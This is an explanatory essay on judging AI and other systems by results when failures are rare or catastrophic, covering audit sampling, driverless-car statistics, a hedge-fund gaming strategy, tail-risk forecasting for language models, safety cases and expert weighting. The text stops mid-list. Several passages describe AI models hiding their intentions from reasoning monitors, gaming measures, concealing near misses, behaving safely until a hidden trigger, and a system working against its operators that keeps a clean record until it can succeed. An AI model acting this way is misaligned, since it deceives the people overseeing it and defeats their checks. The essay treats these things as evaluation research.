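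Reading a model's transcripts is slow. According to Kapoor and colleagues, those from a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and even automated analysis may miss important behaviour. The method also depends on models writing down their intentions. Developers should therefore not punish a model in training for what its written reasoning reveals, because the model could learn to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such punishment.

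An evaluator can also audit a random sample of cases months later, when hidden damage has had time to appear. Suppose a system cheats in 10 of 10,000 cases and the evaluator audits 5% of all cases. The chance of catching at least one instance of cheating is about 40%, assuming that auditors always recognise it. Random audits therefore catch common cheating easily but can miss rare cheating, and they can't reveal a concealed risk that hasn't yet caused a loss. Because of the delay, the developer may also have replaced the model before the audit is finished.

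Finally, somebody other than the system and its maker should record the results. In the Kenyan trial, assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned patients to record the results. New York's hospitals reported how sick their own heart patients were, and reporting sicker patients made a hospital's adjusted death rate look better. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that the share of bypass patients whom hospitals recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from about 7% to 17% in two years. Some of that rise may have come from more careful recording, but the patients' actual health is unlikely to have changed so quickly.

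Independent recorders are harder to influence, but a sufficiently capable system might deceive them too, a danger Ought had in mind when it warned about corrupted records. The recorders may also depend on the company whose system they are judging. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

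## Catastrophic and irreversible outcomes

An evaluator can guard a measure against gaming and still learn nothing about the worst outcomes, because scoring by results requires failures that can be counted. This can fail for three reasons, and collecting more results helps only with the first. A failure may be so rare that no study of a practical size contains one, as with deaths in driverless cars. The score may come too late to act on, as when investors discover a fund's reckless strategy only after the money is gone. Or the failure may kill the people who would have recorded it, as a large enough nuclear war or engineered pandemic would.

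### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure. If every case carries the same risk, p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the evaluator rules out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

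p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 operations without a death. The true rate may be far lower than these bounds. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3.

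Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and showing that they were safer than human drivers would take far longer.

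| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than people's, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Death rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| Death rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion |
| Death rate 5% lower than people's | 215 billion |

The last two rows assume a statistical power of 80%.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance, but it matters for much safer cars. For a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate, the formula behind the last two rows gives 177 million miles, which must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

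### What Waymo's miles can settle

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes.

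| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Deaths | 3, at the 2013 national rate | No separate figure | Unknown |

The first three rows show clear differences. The reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%, even allowing for chance in a count of only three. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to find a significant difference in deaths alone. Even if its cars had been involved in no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national rate.

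Waymo's low rate of serious crashes doesn't show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. If all three of its serious crashes had been fatal, its cars would have killed people about as often as human drivers do, despite nearly eliminating serious injuries. This is unlikely, because whatever prevents serious crashes should also prevent most deadly ones, but that is an argument about causes rather than a measured result.

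An independent study supports the results for more common outcomes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which of 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept only 22%. The study therefore still relies on some expert judgment, although on an easier question than whether a car drove well.

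Waymo's comparator is also the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, sober drivers have roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 470 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as sober drivers, and more to show that it is as safe as the best human drivers.

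Waymo's crash comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo pools the miles from many versions of its software, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. The pooled record is evidence of a new release's safety only if that release is at least as safe as the earlier ones, which Waymo tries to establish with separate tests beforehand.

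### Why testing can't certify extreme reliability

Regulators expect aircraft makers to limit catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand machines running constantly.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether software engineers could avoid such long tests. One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli concluded that this still takes far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version can catch another's mistakes. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, independently of each other, they fail together once in a million hours. But suppose both teams misread the same instruction,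 causing both versions to fail together once in 100,000 hours. Tests of each version alone would barely reveal this, yet the rate of joint failure would be more than ten times the claimed one. Checking the claimed rate directly would take about three million hours of joint testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year from a different calculation. Suppose that before a test, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is

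t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. A failure-free test supports confidence for roughly as long as the test lasted. More confidence requires other evidence, such as a very simple design.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes research that applies this idea to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The research calculates how much driving without a death should add to people's existing confidence in a car. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and 10% sure that it equals the human rate. After 275 million miles without a death, they should be 99% sure of the lower rate. If they were only 50% sure at the start, they should be 94% sure. The result therefore depends on their initial confidence, which comes from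 expert judgment.

The post also accepts that the usual assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong, but defends calculations that rely on it. If the evidence is too weak to support a claim even under constant conditions, it is certainly too weak to support that claim on real roads, where conditions change.

### A strategy that looks skilled until it fails

Rare failures are harder to detect when risking them improves the score in the meantime. Foster and Young (2007) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a fund manager with no skill can match a skilled manager's steady profits for years.

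Suppose a fund has £95. The manager sells 100 promises, for 5p each, to pay £1 if some unlikely event happens that year, such as a sharp fall in the stock market. The event has a 5% chance, so the price is fair. The fund now holds £100. If the event doesn't happen, the fund has gained 5.26%. If it does, the fund pays out all £100. The average result is 0.95 × £100 = £95, so the strategy makes no money on average.

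| Years | Chance that the fund still exists | Value of an initial £100 if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | £105 |
| 5 | 77% | £129 |
| 10 | 60% | £167 |
| 20 | 36% | £279 |

In every row, the chance multiplied by the value is £100. Foster and Young's theorem generalises this. A fund that aims to multiply its money, relative to an ordinary investment, by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on can succeed with a probability of at least 1/(x₁ × x₂ × …). With a target of an extra 10% a year for ten years, it can succeed 38.6% of the time.

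Ordinary statistics make such a fund look better than an honest one. Its return is the same every year until the collapse, so its measured Sharpe ratio has no upper limit. Daily figures don't reveal the risk either, because the manager can sell the promises and let them expire within a single day each year.

Choosing by results makes the problem worse. Suppose a company tests 100 trading agents for five years. Half have no skill and match the market, and the other half run Foster and Young's strategy. About 39 of the agents running the strategy will survive, and they will rank above all the others. This can happen without anyone intending it. Foster and Young point out that a manager may sincerely believe that he has outsmarted the market, and an AI agent trained on profits could learn to sell insurance because it was profitable in most of the training data. Outside finance, an AI system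 that runs a factory could similarly cut costs by neglecting a safety valve that the factory needs once in twenty years.

Foster and Young also considered paying bonuses only when the fund reaches a new high, delaying bonuses for years, making managers invest their own money, and fining them for losses. None of these separates skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delaying bonuses fails because the bonus grows in step with the chance of losing it. A fine large enough to deter an unskilled manager also deters a skilled one, who would do better privately investing the deposit that covers the fine. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, a 2010 journal article, concludes that no pay scheme can distinguish the two using their returns alone. Pay reforms have to come with openness about what the fund owns and how it trades.

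Someone who saw the list of promises could work out the possible loss in minutes. The evaluator therefore needs to see the agent's trades as well as its profits, which is a form of process supervision. Checking the trades is harder if the agent spreads the risk over thousands of complicated contracts that no person can follow.

### When one failure ends the series

Averaging over many trials makes sense when a bad result in one trial doesn't affect the others. Suppose an AI manager raises a company's profits by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of bankrupting it. An investor with a small share in each of 1,000 such companies should do well, since about ten will fail each year and total profits will still grow by about 9%. But someone who owns a single company and uses the system for 50 years has a 39% chance of losing it, after which there are no later profits to make up for the loss.

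When a risk threatens humanity as a whole, everyone is in the same position as the single owner. An average over imaginary copies of the world can describe the odds, but gains in the copies that survive can't make up for ruin in the real one. An evaluator should therefore report the average gain and the chance of ruin separately, and the chance of ruin should cover the whole period in which people expect to use the system.

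Small trials are the usual protection, and Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. This works for cars because each crash harms only a few people and the company can repair the rest of the fleet. It works much less well if the damage doesn't depend on the size of the trial. A dangerous virus designed by an AI system could spread just as far after escaping from a small laboratory as from a large one.

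Records also understate risk when they leave out failures. If 100 funds run Foster and Young's strategy, about 77 remain after five years. A database that lists only open funds then shows gains of 5.26% every year and no losses, although the average gain across all 100 funds was zero.

Driverless cars have a milder version of this problem. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because only Waymo had published its mileage. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, fourteen months after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. A study of only the companies still operating would leave Cruise out. Evaluators can prevent this by listing every system at the start and continuing to count those that fail.

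A record of past failures can't include one that nobody survived. No nuclear war has wiped out humanity in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule of three would put the yearly chance below 3.7%. But anybody alive to do this calculation would see the same record whether the risk had been 3% a year or a thousandth of that. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers dispute how far it weakens the evidence. Some reply that survival is still some evidence against a high risk, because a high risk would have made it unlikely that anyone would be here to ask. The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave many people alive, because the survivors would remember them.

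### Near misses and simulated tests

An evaluator who can't count disasters might estimate their number by counting near misses or lesser accidents and multiplying by a fixed ratio. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that factories have about 29 minor injuries and 300 harmless accidents for every major injury. The method assumes that small and large accidents have the same causes and that the ratio stays constant.

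Waymo's figures allow a rough test of this assumption. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 crashes with an injury. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. A likely reason is that Waymo's cars have a different mix of accidents. Nearly half of their injury crashes (88) were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious recent crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

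The human ratio overstated the danger in this case, but it would understate the danger of a system that rarely makes small mistakes and occasionally makes a terrible one. The right ratio has to come from the system itself, and measuring it requires data on serious accidents, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

In industry, the ratio has led people to underestimate the risk of disaster. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. The panel that investigated BP's refineries afterwards found that the company had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. But many personal injuries come from slips and falls, and preventing them does little to prevent explosions.

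Simulation can test a system in disasters missing from its real-world record. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the mistakes that kill people now. But it assumes that the simulated drivers react realistically and that past human crashes include the most important dangers. The cars could also have a fault that no human driver shares, which these crashes might not reveal.

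### Extrapolating from the tail

The problem of scale is especially large for language models. Developers often test them on a thousand prompts or fewer, while people send deployed models billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 acceptable answers are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work led by Anthropic, extract more from each test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts, so a refusal shouldn't count as zero risk. The researchers estimate this chance for every prompt and study how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. In the range they tested, it followed approximately

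−log p(n) = c · n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the chance of a harmful answer to the worst prompt expected among n prompts, and c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the chance has gone from −6 to −4, so its absolute value has shrunk by a third. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts will shrink it by a third of its remaining size.

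| Number of prompts | Logarithm (base 10) of the worst prompt's chance | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.8 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating up to 90,000 more prompts that asked four models for instructions on making dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both accuracy figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average.

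The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. It also assumes that the curve continues, but the researchers checked it only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of it, created by altering the model's internal activity. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer to some question 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers say 500 samples are enough to estimate rates that low, whereas 500 samples from the original would have only a 5% chance of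 including a harmful answer. The method can miss harmful answers that the unsafe version hardly ever gives.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models will use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the prompts as well as the model, so a rate for one group of users may not apply to another. The paper also notes that OpenAI's simulation of real use, which measures how common various behaviours are, is less precise for rarer behaviours.

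All these techniques need a description of the bad behaviour to recognise it by, and the behaviour must have a measurable chance of occurring in the test. If a model misbehaves only after a signal that no test prompt contains, the tail of its test results may look safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo's version lists the hazards its cars could create, sets a standard for each, and records the evidence that the cars meet it before a release. A safety case can cover events that have never happened, which a count of results cannot. But it depends on expert judgment, because it assumes that the list of hazards is complete and that the reviewers understand the evidence.

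The argument itself may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the consequence in 2010:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) · P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) · P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the possible flaw. Refining the calculation would barely change that total, but having independent people look for flaws might reduce it a lot.

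Results can still test the process that produces safety cases. Waymo uses its crash record this way. If cars approved through this process in several cities had rates of ordinary crashes as low as expected, its approval for another city deserves more trust. A low rate of ordinary crashes is much weaker evidence that the process is right about a type of failure that hasn't yet occurred anywhere.

### Do disasters give warning?

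Many engineers would reply that evaluators seldom have to wait for a disaster, because most disasters have measurable precursors. Several famous accidents support this view, but at least two cases count against it.

| Case | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, and operators there made a similar mistake |
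| *Challenger* space shuttle, 1986 | Hot gas had damaged the rocket seals on earlier flights |
| Heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial | No difference in fainting, heart failure or non-fatal heart attacks |
| Foster and Young's fund | None in the returns, but plenty in the list of promises |

The accidents show that warnings often exist but that people can see them and carry on. Sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA came to accept the seal damage because the shuttle kept returning safely. Under scoring by results, each successful flight counted as evidence that the damage was harmless.

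Lists like this one also exaggerate how useful warnings are, because investigators search for precursors after a disaster, and hardly anybody searches the records of plants and rockets where nothing went wrong. To find out whether a sign is useful, an evaluator has to choose it in advance, then count how often it is a false alarm and how often a disaster happens without it.

Precursors work best when failures range from minor to severe, minor and severe failures share causes, and the minor ones happen often enough to measure. Driving largely meets these conditions, so Waymo's injury record provides some evidence about deaths, though not enough to establish the death rate. The heart drugs didn't meet them, because the only sign of harm was the deaths themselves.

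Developers can also make a good precursor unreliable by training on it. A fall in near misses, like a fall in the cheating rate that METR measures, could then mean that the AI has become better at hiding them rather than safer. Keeping some monitors out of training would help developers tell which has happened.

The hardest case would be a capable system that was working against its operators. It would gain nothing from a small attempt that exposed it, so its record might stay clean until an attempt was likely to succeed. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, and researchers disagree about how likely one is. But as long as one is possible, operators would see a clean record whether or not the system was working against them, so they need evidence about how it works before giving it control over anything they couldn't recover.

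## What to do when experts and results disagree

A safety case brings experts back as judges, so an evaluator will often have both expert opinions and results for the same system, and sometimes they conflict. Suppose a panel of doctors thinks that a fifth of an AI system's treatment plans are unsafe, but the patients who followed those plans did better than usual. Dismissing the doctors as out of date or the results as a fluke would waste evidence, because the conflict could come from a mistake by the doctors, a poor measure, or a dangerous system whose harms haven't appeared yet.

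### The four combinations

| Experts' verdict | Result | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Good | Whether the experts and the measure share a blind spot, such as harm that appears years later |
| Approve | Bad | Bad luck, people who didn't carry out the plan, or experts who are out of their depth |
| Object | Good | Good luck, an unmeasured harm, a gamed measure, or experts who are out of their depth |
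| Object | Bad | Whether people who shared the objection helped to cause the failure |

In the last row, the system is usually at fault, but not always. If a doctor distrusts a plan and gives half the recommended dose, the patient's poor recovery doesn't show that the plan was wrong. When experts approve and results are bad, the number of cases matters most. One death after a sensible operation may be bad luck, but the heart drugs that cardiologists expected to save lives killed too many patients for luck to explain.

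The third row is the hardest to interpret because a superhuman system, a lucky one and a cheating one would all produce this pattern. Luck is the easiest explanation to check, since the evaluator can calculate how likely it is from the number of cases. A single good result proves little. For example, if one treatment works for 70% of patients and another works for 90%, choosing the worse one still succeeds 70% of the time.

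Before showing the experts any results, the evaluator can look for unmeasured harm by asking them what they expect to go wrong, in which patients, and by when. If doctors predict that a drug plan will damage patients' kidneys within a year, a blood test can check the prediction. An expert who can't name the harm may still have noticed a problem, as the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update did. To look for gaming, the evaluator needs a held-out measure.

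Experts are most likely to misjudge a system when it does something they have had no feedback on. For example, a panel may be right about doses, which doctors adjust every day, but wrong about a combination of drugs that nobody has prescribed.

### AlphaGo's move 37

A well-known case of results contradicting expert judgment is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professional players thought gave the opponent too much territory along the side. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had already lost to AlphaGo, found the move strange but soon came to admire it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

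AlphaGo's victory alone doesn't prove that the move was good. AlphaGo made about a hundred moves in that game and might have won despite this one. Fluri and colleagues point out that in chess, people can easily see who won but can't determine whether a superhuman program's individual moves were right. Experts and the result may also both favour a flawed move. In the fourth game, Lee played a 78th move that commentators called brilliant, and he won after AlphaGo replied badly. Later analysis suggested that the right reply would have defeated the move, so it may have succeeded only because of AlphaGo's mistake.

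Go allows a direct test. A strong program could play both sides from the position before move 37, making AlphaGo's move in half the games and the experts' preferred move in the rest. If one move wins 55% of the time and the other 50%, about 1,600 games with each would probably show the difference. Such a test is rarely possible in other fields, because people usually can't return to the same situation and make a different choice.

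AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts, but it deserved a second look because AlphaGo had already beaten strong players. Weak programs also make moves that surprise experts, and most of those moves are bad. An evaluator should therefore give experts' objections less weight the more often the system has been right.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose experts object to 30% of a system's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If a share e of all its answers are wrong, the chance that an answer is wrong after an objection is

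P(wrong | objection) = 0.8e / (0.8e + 0.3(1 − e))

| Share of answers that are right | Chance of error before asking the experts | After an objection | After no objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 23% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.6% | 0.29% |

The experts are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in every row, but their objections are less often correct as errors become rarer. Once the system is right more than about 73% of the time, an answer they object to is more likely to be right than wrong.

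If the system that is right 99% of the time gives 10,000 answers, the experts object to 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 2,970 of the 9,900 right ones. A hospital that dropped every answer they objected to would avoid 80 errors but lose 2,970 correct answers.

Expert objections still help the hospital decide which answers to check. Suppose a thorough check costs £50 and an undetected error costs £5,000. After an objection, the expected cost of an error is 2.6% of £5,000, or about £130, so the check is worth paying for. Without an objection, the expected cost is about £14, so it isn't. The hospital should therefore check an answer when experts object, but not automatically replace it with theirs.

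The calculation treats all objections alike, which undervalues specific ones. Suppose an expert points out that a dose is ten times too high because the system confused two units. If experts raise objections like that against 20% of wrong answers but only 0.1% of right ones, the objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 1% to 67%. A vague feeling that a plan is unusual deserves much less weight.

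The 30% and 80% may also change as the system improves. Its remaining errors may be ones that experts can't see, and if experts object to wrong answers no more often than to right ones, their objections carry no information. The evaluator can estimate both rates only from recent cases with known results, using verdicts the experts gave before learning those results. A second expert's objection adds information only if that expert doesn't simply share the first one's assumptions.

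### Scoring the experts

Evaluators can also use known cases to decide which experts deserve more weight. The most developed method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s for questions where data are scarce, such as the safety of nuclear plants. An evaluator could use it to ask how many patients in 1,000 would suffer kidney damage under an AI system's plans:

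1. Choose "seed" questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the evaluator knows, or will soon know, and the experts don't. Past treatment plans with known results would serve.
2. Ask each expert for three numbers per question: a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure with even odds, and a high figure that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. Count how often the truth falls in each of the four gaps that these numbers create. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
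4. Calculate T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where N is the number of questions, sₖ the actual share in each gap and pₖ the expected one. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
5. Multiply this by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
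6. Set the weight of any expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off to zero, and share the total weight among the others in proportion to their combined scores.
7. Average the experts' whole probability distributions for the real question, using these weights.

Here is an invented panel that has answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | Truths in each gap | Calibration score | Information score | Weight before any cut-off |
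|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Overconfident | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Vague | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 25% |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them. The vague expert's ranges always contained the truth but were too wide to help much. With a cut-off of 5%, the overconfident expert would have no influence, and the other two would have weights of about 75% and 25%.

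Step 7 averages the experts' whole distributions because averaging their figures can give an answer that none of them believes. If one expert is confident that a number is between 0 and 1 and another that it is between 10 and 11, averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 6. In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true number, 200.

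### Does weighting beat a simple average?

Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In an article for Resources, Cooke adds that experts' forecasting skill doesn't correlate with citations or status, so choosing the most eminent people doesn't replace testing them.

The classical model scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the model's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the panel on the rest. Colson and Cooke ran this test on 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), and the classical model scored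 higher in 26. Cooke and his co-authors later extended the set to 49 studies, and the model scored higher in 42.

These results still rely on the model's own score, and weighting scored higher because it produced narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted panels were less well calibrated on average, scoring 0.43 against 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These tests left out one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair to weighting because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for predicting the same question.

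A more persuasive comparison uses distance from the truth, which the model doesn't reward directly. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of predictions on held-out questions. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the better experts had just been lucky, by shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, so some experts really are better than others.

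Weighting therefore probably helps, but by less than the win counts suggest. In the same 49 studies, averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors about 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from using the experts' full ranges, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights reduced the errors by roughly another 12%, and even that figure seems to have been measured on the same questions used to set the weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) also cites some evidence that equal weighting does about as well or only slightly worse. The pattern may be similar for panels of language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert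 Judgement* (2026) found equal averaging competitive when every model was strong but fragile when the panel included unreliable models.

Related seed questions can distort the weights. If all the questions concern one unusually bad flu winter, every expert may miss in the same direction and look poorly calibrated because of that one surprise. In simulations, Calleo (2026), *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that the usual score could reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

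The larger problem with a superhuman system is that seed questions come from cases people already understand. An expert who predicts the results of ordinary plans well may be no better than anyone else at judging a new kind of plan. The evaluator can therefore include some earlier cases in which the system surprised experts and the results are now known. The system can also answer the seed questions and receive a weight based on its answers, provided it didn't see the correct ones in training.

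### Errors that neither experts nor results reveal

When there are no results yet and experts can't say much, evaluators can still find errors with the consistency checks that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed. These checks test whether a system's answers to several questions fit a rule that the right answers must follow, even though nobody knows the right answers. For example, when a chess player has only one legal move, making it can't change the likely result, so an engine should value the position equally before and after the move.

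Even strong engines occasionally contradict themselves. Fluri and colleagues ran the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 400,000 positions and compared its valuation before and after the move it recommended. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the valuation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of cases. Searching deliberately for contradictions, instead of testing random positions, found up to nine times as many. Deliberate search matters for better systems because their contradictions will be rarer.

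In forecasting, the consistency rules come from probability. Suppose a forecaster, asked separately, gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. Someone could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60p each, one paying £1 if the candidate wins and the other £1 if the candidate doesn't. The seller collects £1.20, pays out £1 either way, and keeps 20p. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is.

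Researchers found that more consistent language models also tended to be more accurate forecasters. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. But part of this correlation arises because better models do better at everything, and a check that the probabilities of two opposite events add up to 100% had a correlation of −0.36 on one set. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks without knowing anything about the events by answering 50% to every question.

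*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of removing contradictions from a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news. A language model without special training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but worsened their Brier score by 4%. A model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts removed 82% to 90% of the measured inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The improvement was only 2.7% when the model couldn't see the reasoning. A contradiction is therefore a useful clue to where the reasoning failed, but forcing the numbers to agree may not correct the error.

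In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to explain why passing consistency checks can't show that forecasts are right. If nobody can construct bets that guarantee a profit against a set of forecasts, some coherent set of probabilities fits them, and no further test of those forecasts alone can show them to be irrational. But the probabilities can still be very inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in a desert is consistent, even though it rains there on far fewer than 90% of days.

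### A combined procedure

An evaluator should decide in advance which evidence will settle a disagreement between experts and results. Good results should outweigh a general objection from experts if the results are plentiful, the evaluator can attribute them to the system, and every failure is recoverable. If an expert names a harm that is irreversible or that the results couldn't yet show, the objection should prevail until someone has tested it, even if the system has an excellent record on ordinary cases.

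Before release, the system should pass four tests:

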